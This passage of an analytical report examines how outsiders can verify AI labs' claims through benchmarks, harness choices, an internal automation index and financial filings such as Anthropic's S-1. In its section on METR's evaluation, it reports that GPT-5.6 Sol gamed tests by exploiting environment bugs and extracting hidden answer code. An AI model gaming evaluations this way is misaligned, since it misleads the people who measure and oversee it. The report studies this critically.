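Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmarks, used a different hallucination test and got 51% for Astra and 92% for the previous model, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Both tests found a large improvement, but OpenAI's 4.2% alone would give a reader a very different idea of how often the model hallucinates.

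### How many claims outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined whether outsiders could verify labs' claims using only the information released with them. It rated 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to run the test. Astra's hallucination score has the last two problems.

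The study is a proof of concept with a small sample. Even if the 61 claims were a random draw from all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated a larger set of 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the lowest share rated well supported, at 26.3%. The two studies used different documents and standards, so their percentages aren't comparable, but most claims fell short in both.

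### Where the labs' figures held up

Epoch AI checked developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, against its own measurements for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. For each developer, it chose the best-performing model it had tested.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
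| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral hadn't reported a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. The standard error was about 1.0, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

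The comparison could only have detected large exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a single score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points to stand out. The comparison also covers only one model per developer and one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which is unusually easy to repeat because a program can mark the answers and the model needs no tools.

An accurate score on one test doesn't show that a lab's other scores are accurate either. Meta's GPQA Diamond figure for Llama 4 Maverick was within the margin of error. But Forlini recounts that in 2025 Meta denied boosting Llama 4's results by testing an internal version of the model, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" them.

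OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 also held up on a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in which models write code for real software projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reproduced the scores using OpenAI's own coding harness, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

A lab can report a correct score and still overstate what it shows. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general would also need evidence from open-ended questions and from other fields, such as medicine and engineering. They found the claim of general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported. GPQA doesn't test reasoning outside science, so repeating it, however carefully,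 can't settle that claim.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

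| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

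OpenAI had made the case for those features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which investigates GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that testers should use the changed settings because its own products do.

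ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. Both positions are reasonable, since a customer wants to know what the product can do with its normal features, while someone comparing models or plotting progress needs them all tested under the same conditions.

Scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable, but TNW notes that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Harnesses can help rival models just as much. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

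The adapter results also suggest why OpenAI's figure changed. The draft announcement gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort, and the final version gave the 99.9% from high effort. A disclaimer on the announcement says scores are "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best of six similar results added only about a percentage point here, but it could add more on a noisier test.

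Outsiders could sort out this dispute because ARC Prize published both sets of results and its testing code. Repeating the work would be expensive, since the 12 runs in the table cost nearly $360,000 in total.

### When a model cheats

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different results because the model often cheated (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

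METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. The choice also affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

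A model that cheats on a task hasn't demonstrated the skill the task tests, so counting those attempts as successes would overstate its ability. But it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so counting all those attempts as failures could understate its ability. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The independent evaluation therefore relied partly on the lab's own numbers. Forecasters also can't use the judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

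METR had more than ordinary access to Sol, including its raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. A tester without the raw reasoning would probably miss some of the cheating and report a higher score.

### Faults in the test itself

An outsider who reruns a benchmark exactly will also reproduce its errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, because models had increasingly seen the older test's material in training. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Over eight months, the best models' score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

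OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

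Some faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests check for details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions. Some instructions omit requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests accept incomplete solutions.

A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all 144 were broken, the model would still have passed 56 of the 200 tasks that the researcher judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers did. Those passes may come from lax tests, good guesses about unstated requirements, or having seen the real solution in training. Removing only the broken tasks that models fail would therefore not correct the score.

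OpenAI deserves credit for publishing faults in a test it had recommended. Its estimate of those faults could be too low, because the detailed review left out the 445 tasks that weren't flagged. CAIS reproduced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score, which shows that the score was accurate on this benchmark, but it may still be a poor measure of programming ability.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Some claims don't come from a test that an outsider could repeat. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the labs. It reports that Claude now writes over 80% of the company's merged code. An outsider with access to the code and its revision history could at least recalculate that figure.

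A later claim depends much more on judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported. The company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the definitions of the two levels that matter most here:

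- At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises, and AI can do most of the task itself.

Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic got these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

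Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators.

The estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work depends on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. If a stricter rater moved half of the AL4 work down to AL3, the estimate would fall to 13%, but the share at AL3 or above wouldn't change. A separate Claude rater might make the same mistakes as the first, so its agreement would be weaker evidence than a human's.

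A capability score also depends on how tasks are weighted. In a hypothetical lab, AI leads 26 of 100 kinds of task, but those tasks take up only 5% of staff time. The lab could truthfully report either 26% or 5%.

Anthropic drew its tasks from July's records, so the February figure may describe how staff would have done July's work in February. That sensibly holds the mix of tasks constant, but it would miss work that was common in February and had disappeared by July.

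A proper check would need:

- The sampling rules, the sampled tasks and the weight given to each category.
- Records of how staff did comparable work in February and August.
- Ratings of a random subset by people who don't know Claude's ratings, including some from outside Anthropic.
- Ratings of the same subset by another company's model, to see whether Claude favours itself.
- The results under slightly stricter and looser definitions of "leads".

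Automatic records can help with part of this. In a separate study of its coding tool, Anthropic had a model sort sessions by type and then compared the labels with usage logs. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But a log of code changes doesn't show whether the AI or the person was leading.

An outside review of earlier evidence suggests that such checks are worth doing. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey about model use. It also cited its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

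*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more concrete measures. Labs would disclose how long models typically work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much computing power they use to run models internally. They could give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. The paper also proposes that labs report internal models' scores on public benchmarks, though one of its two examples is SWE-bench Pro. These measures are less open to interpretation than "leads", but only someone with access to the lab's records could verify them.

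### What ordinary access can test

Outsiders can test a claim through ordinary access when the lab has released the model, the test is available, and the lab has fully described its set-up. The table sorts the labs' claims by what outsiders can do to test them without special permission.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's score on an available test | Repeat it | Often the exact settings |
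| A released model's score on someone else's private test | Ask the test's owner to run it | The questions |
| A score on the lab's own private test | Try a similar test | The questions and the grading rules |
| A score that depends on special settings | Measure the version that customers get | The lab's version or settings |
| An unreleased model's score | Nothing until release | The model |
| AI's share of the lab's research | Nothing | The lab's records |

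Dangerous capabilities often fall into the fourth row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI measured its cybersecurity scores without the safeguards that apply to customers. An outsider who ran the same test through a normal account could get a much lower score even if OpenAI's figure were correct.

The fifth row covers the three unreleased models at the end of Anthropic's capability chart. If Anthropic releases one, outsiders can test it, but the released version may differ from the one on the chart. Anthropic would have to say which version it measured before anyone could use the new result to check the old one.

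To check a trend, outsiders also need to re-measure the older models, using the same version of the test and the same harness. Otherwise, a change in the test can look like progress. Labs eventually withdraw old models, and outsiders can then re-measure them only if the labs have published their parameters.

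## Checking the claims against money and computing power

Training costs money, and the payments leave records outside the lab. Cloud companies keep copies of their bills, banks keep records of balances, and a lab that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish accounts, as Anthropic did in October 2026. Readers can use accounts to estimate the most compute a lab could have used and roughly how much of it went into research. Accounts also show how much the lab stands to gain if investors expect rapid progress. But they don't include training losses, scaling forecasts or lists of runs, so readers can use them to identify some false scaling claims but not to confirm true ones.

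### How much compute a sum of money buys

Four numbers are enough for an estimate:

compute = (money ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × chip speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in training. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose a lab has $1 billion and rents chips at $2 an hour. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and runs at 35% utilisation.

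- The money buys 500 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10^12 chip-seconds.
- Each chip does 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
- The total is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

On these assumptions, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, costs about $160 million. At that rate, a lab that spent $1 billion on compute can't have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP.

This is an upper bound because it assumes that every dollar went into one run. The other inputs are guesses. At $1 an hour and 50% utilisation, the same money buys 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, and at $4 and 25% it buys 2.3 × 10^26, an eightfold range. Newer chips also do more work per dollar. Anyone accusing a lab of exaggerating should therefore check whether the claim is still impossible at the lowest plausible price and the highest plausible speed.

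The bound can't show that a lab has understated its compute. A lab might do so to make its recipe look better or to avoid a law that applies only above a compute threshold.

### Anthropic's accounts

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Most of it is the prospectus, which investors are supposed to read before they buy. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

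The figures below come from four accounts of the filing: Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

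| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.59 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Operating loss | 0.55 | 2.98 | 8.06 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Charge for notes and similar instruments | 1.0 | 5.4 | 34.3 | 72.4 | Most of the net loss |
| Net loss | 1.53 | 8.31 | 41.97 | 80.75 | 23.29 |

Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of its spending. The company had raised billions of dollars through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules required the company to record that increase as a loss, even though it paid out no cash. Treating the 2025 net loss as spending on training would give a bound of 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly six times the bound based on that year's compute bill of $7.3 billion.

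The line in Anthropic's accounts that matters for scaling claims is "compute and infrastructure", which rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. It also finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly, roughly tripling each year.

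Compute doesn't rise in proportion to spending, however, because its price depends on the contract. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts. Anthropic says this compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. If the short-term price were double the long-term price, $10 billion split evenly between the two would buy only three-quarters as much compute as $10 billion spent at the long-term price. Predicting Anthropic's future compute from its spending trend therefore requires knowing which prices it is paying.

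### What the commitments add

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that this total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed amount.

These promises support the argument that labs believe their own forecasts. A company that expected its models to stop improving would be reckless to make them. But not all of them are binding. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that from 2027 Anthropic can leave a deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, whereas a $110 billion contract with Amazon runs until 2036. Most of the spending is also far in the future. Only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at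 the end of September.

If Anthropic's compute bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would spend roughly $100 billion over the 12 months from October 2026. The $69.8 billion already due would cover about two-thirds of that. This comparison is rough because some payments are for equipment whose cost the accounts spread over several years. Still, it suggests that spending commitments support the trend for another year. It doesn't measure how good the resulting models will be, and much of the new capacity will serve customers.

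### Technical statements in the filing

The prospectus discloses that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to better protect the model's parameters from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls this a pause, but the filing's wording, as NDTV reports it, is that Anthropic delayed pretraining.

Anthropic gives much less detail about the training itself. It states in the prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That description would fit both a run of 10^25 FLOP and one a hundred times larger.

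In the risk factors of its amended filing, which warn investors what could go wrong, Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. It bases this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. This capability forecast has no date, measure or margin of error, and the estimates behind it are private. The forecast matters because, in thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

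### Which figures the auditor's opinion covers

An auditor's opinion is a signed statement that a company's accounts are fairly presented and free of material error. SEC rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, which for Anthropic cover the years up to 2025. The interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo notes.

So the audit opinion doesn't cover the figures that attracted the most attention, including the $16.3 billion of first-half revenue, the $80.7 billion loss and the first operating profit. It also leaves out well over half of what Anthropic had spent on compute since the start of 2023, because spending has grown so fast. An auditor normally makes limited enquiries about interim figures, but that is much less work than an audit. The first audited figures for 2026 should arrive with Anthropic's annual report in 2027.

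Some of the numbers in the offering are not part of the accounts, including the counts of large customers, run-rate revenue, and the more than fourfold gain in "compute efficiency" that Anthropic listed among its third-quarter highlights on a web page for investors. The efficiency claim is the closest of these to a scaling claim, but its meaning depends on which ratio the company uses. Revenue per dollar of compute can rise if Anthropic raises prices or puts idle chips to use. Only a gain in model quality per FLOP would be relevant to a scaling law.

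SEC review doesn't replace an independent audit. SEC staff read draft filings and ask questions, but they don't inspect the company's records. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the accuracy of the prospectus.

### Run-rate revenue against reported revenue

Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. Anthropic defines it as usage fees from the past 28 days times 13, plus monthly subscription fees times 12, according to the National Law Review.

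In May 2026, Anthropic announced a revenue run rate of over $47 billion, which *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) used to value the company before the public filing. The filing later showed revenue of $11.56 billion for April to June, or about $46 billion a year. The two figures are within about 2% of each other, and a small difference is expected because revenue was growing and they cover different periods. Anthropic's announcement held up well against the quarterly figure, though that figure is unaudited.

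A correct run rate can still mislead a reader who mistakes it for a year's revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, but its revenue for the 12 months to September was about $35 billion. The larger number is a forecast based on the assumption that customers will keep spending at the recent rate. It could be too low if growth continues, or too high if customers leave, and many have no long-term contract.

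OpenAI's revenue is harder to determine. In September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives $50 billion for the end of November and roughly the same for two months earlier. The sources may have been counting different things, or one of them may have been wrong, but there is no way to tell without published accounts.

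The same article gives a reason not to use revenue to check technical progress. It attributes OpenAI's flat sales largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. But on OpenAI's own chart, GPT-6.2 Astra has a far lower loss than the company's models of a year earlier, so pretraining was improving quickly by that measure even though customers were unimpressed.

### From total spending to one training run

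A lab's compute bill covers three broad uses: serving customers, research, and the final training runs of the models it releases. Scaling claims are usually about the final training runs, which are the hardest of the three to identify in the accounts.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down Anthropic's compute costs for the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic treats compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't check the allocation behind the estimate.

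Under the earlier example's assumptions, $5.93 billion buys about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for about 37 runs of 10^26 FLOP or one run 37 times that size. The accounts are therefore compatible with McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. They are also compatible with the opposite, because the money would have paid for several models well above that threshold and left a lot for experiments.

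In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports on OpenAI's finances and Epoch's own estimates of individual training runs. It put the total at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for serving users. By this estimate, most of the research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

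If the same holds for Anthropic, the upper limit on its largest run is much lower than its total spending suggests. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion went into final runs, it would have bought about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, shared among every model the company trained in those six months. The one-fifth share is invented, and Anthropic would have to provide the real figure.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published a training cost that was accurate as the lab defined it but widely misread. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gave a total of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

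Outsiders could test this figure because DeepSeek also published the model's size and the amount of training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6·N·D rule. With a chip speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 35% utilisation, the formula at the start of this section gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for $5.576 million. The two estimates are close, so the claimed cost is about right for a model of that size trained on that much data.

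DeepSeek stated in the same report that the sum covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The sum also left out salaries, and the $2 was an assumed price rather than an actual charge. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

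Many commentators nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American labs. On 27 January 2025, as DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. The number of chip-hours and the arithmetic were both correct, so an auditor who confirmed them would not have prevented the misunderstanding.

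The omission matters for forecasts too. A forecaster can use the cost of the final run to estimate what it would take to train the same model again, but not what the next improvement will cost. If most gains now come from better recipes, as Kaplan believes, most of the spending on progress goes to the experiments that found those recipes.

### What investors' expectations are worth

Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83, above the range it had first set. They ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering closed on 20 November, and the banks managing it used their full option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion at $83 each, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold. The shares later fell below $83 for a time, but by December they were 45% above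 it.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it has promised. That is roughly 43 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, so most of the value rests on growth that hasn't happened yet. If a chart had led investors to value the company 1% more highly, its shareholders would have gained $15 billion, twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

Some of the arrangements reduce the temptation to inflate claims. The co-founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, so they would lose money too if an inflated claim were exposed within that time. But other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

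Investment by Anthropic's suppliers is weaker evidence for its scaling predictions than their expertise would suggest. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the public one. These companies probably understand the technology better than almost any other investor, but they also make or sell the chips and computing services Anthropic buys. Part of their money may therefore return to them as revenue even if the models improve more slowly than Anthropic expects.

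### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI also filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Associated Press, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. OpenAI then put off its listing until 2027, so the prospectus has stayed private.

That leaves outsiders with what OpenAI announces and what its staff and investors tell reporters. The company says it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has about $750 billion in computing commitments by the end of the decade and loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue. OpenAI has not published audited accounts or how it divides its compute between research and customers. A compute bound for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has to start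 from leaked or estimated figures, while one for Claude can start from a filing with legal consequences.

### What a financial audit does not test

Financial auditors compare a company's books with contracts, invoices and bank records. They check that the company has recorded revenue in the right period and included what it owes. They have no reason to check a model's loss curve, because the accounts would be identical whether Anthropic's latest model had a loss of 0.225 or 0.245.

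Forecasts of model quality are outside an audit for the same reason. Auditors do examine some predictions, such as the estimates used to value the convertible notes, because those affect the balance sheet, but a model's predicted loss does not affect it.

A financial audit also doesn't produce a list of training runs. When a company abandons a half-built factory, it has to write off the cost, and readers of the accounts may notice. But under American accounting rules, a lab normally records research and development costs as expenses when it incurs them, so failed and successful training runs both appear as spending on compute. An auditor could confirm every dollar of that spending without learning that a model had failed. To link the spending to particular runs, the auditor would have to match the bills to the lab's own logs.

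Auditors also ignore errors too small to influence an investor. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at 0.5% to 1% of revenue. For Anthropic's first half of 2026, 1% would be $163 million, about the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier calculation. The cost of a frontier-scale run could therefore be recorded in the wrong category without changing the auditor's opinion.

A clean audit still has some value for judging a scaling claim. It makes the upper bound trustworthy, because an outside auditor has checked the total spent on compute. It is also mild evidence that the company keeps careful records in general.

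### Legal liability for technical claims

American law is stricter about a prospectus than about a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors don't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, and the company is liable even if it was careful. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. The auditor is liable only for the accounts it audited.

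The law makes no exception for technical subjects, but the kind of statement matters:

- A measured result is a statement of fact. If Anthropic had printed a wrong loss figure in its prospectus and the error was material, it could have been liable even for an honest mistake.
- A forecast or opinion is harder to attack. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A scaling prediction might fail that test if the lab had quietly dropped a large run that contradicted it.
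- Courts usually dismiss vague praise, such as a promise of remarkable progress, because no reasonable investor would rely on it.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't protect a forecast in Anthropic's prospectus, although courts can still consider the warnings under an older doctrine. Anthropic devoted 94 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. Its later forecasts, in annual reports or calls with investors, can qualify for the Act's protection.

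According to Anthropic (2026), its registration took effect on 18 November. Kaplan's loss figures were published separately on 4 December, so Section 11 doesn't cover them. Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, could cover them, because it applies to any public statement connected with trading in shares, including shares in private companies such as OpenAI. But investors who sue under it have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

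Liability is an incomplete check even on claims in a prospectus. Investors can recover only if they lost money, and those who paid $83 had a gain by December. A lawsuit also comes years after the claim, when the models are obsolete.

Labs also have a legal reason to publish less, because they can be sued for errors in a loss curve only if they publish it. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone isn't fraud under Rule 10b-5, and no disclosure rule requires companies to report model losses or training runs.

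### Canada's rule for mining companies

Regulators have faced a similar problem in mining, where companies sell shares based on technical estimates that investors can't check. In the mid-1990s, a small Canadian company, Bre-X Minerals, announced a gold deposit at Busang in Indonesia. Its estimates rose to about 71 million ounces, and its market value reached around C$6 billion. In 1997, a prospective partner, Freeport-McMoRan, drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found almost no gold. An independent consultant, Strathcona Mineral Services, then confirmed that someone had added gold to Bre-X's samples.

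An outside engineering firm calculated Bre-X's resource estimates, but it relied on the company's own samples, much as someone who refits a lab's published points relies on the lab's own data. Bre-X had also crushed entire drill cores for testing instead of following the usual practice of keeping half of each, which left very little for anyone to re-test.

Canada's securities regulators responded with National Instrument 43-101, which took effect in 2001. A mining company that gives investors an estimate for an important property must base it on the work of a "qualified person". This is an engineer or geoscientist who has at least five years' relevant experience and belongs to a professional body that can discipline them. In many cases the company must also file a public technical report. The expert must sign the report, explain in it how they verified the data, and normally visit the site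 beforehand. For certain reports, including many from companies new to the market, the expert must be independent of the company.

The rule also controls how companies describe uncertainty. They have to classify mineral resources as measured, indicated or inferred, depending on how thoroughly they have sampled the ground, and they can't add inferred resources to the other two categories to report a larger total.

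| Rule for a mine | Equivalent for a scaling prediction | How well it would transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified person signs the estimate | A named expert signs the prediction | Poorly at present, because no professional body licenses such experts |
| The expert visits the site and verifies the data | The expert re-measures saved models on the held-out text | Well, because the test is cheap and repeatable |
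| Categories reflect how well the ground has been sampled | Categories reflect how far the prediction extends beyond the pilot runs | Well |
| The technical report is public | The runs and the fit are public | Poorly, because rivals could copy the recipe |

The difference in the last row is fundamental because a mining company holds legal rights to its land, so a rival who reads the report can't dig up the gold. A lab has no comparable protection for most of what it learns from a training run. So labs would probably need to give the regulator a full report and publish a shorter one.

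Unlike an ore deposit, which doesn't change while geologists measure it, the model in a scaling prediction doesn't exist yet, and the lab may change the recipe before training it. The expert could vouch for the pilot runs, the fit and the stated margin of error, but would have to add that the prediction holds only for the recipe described.

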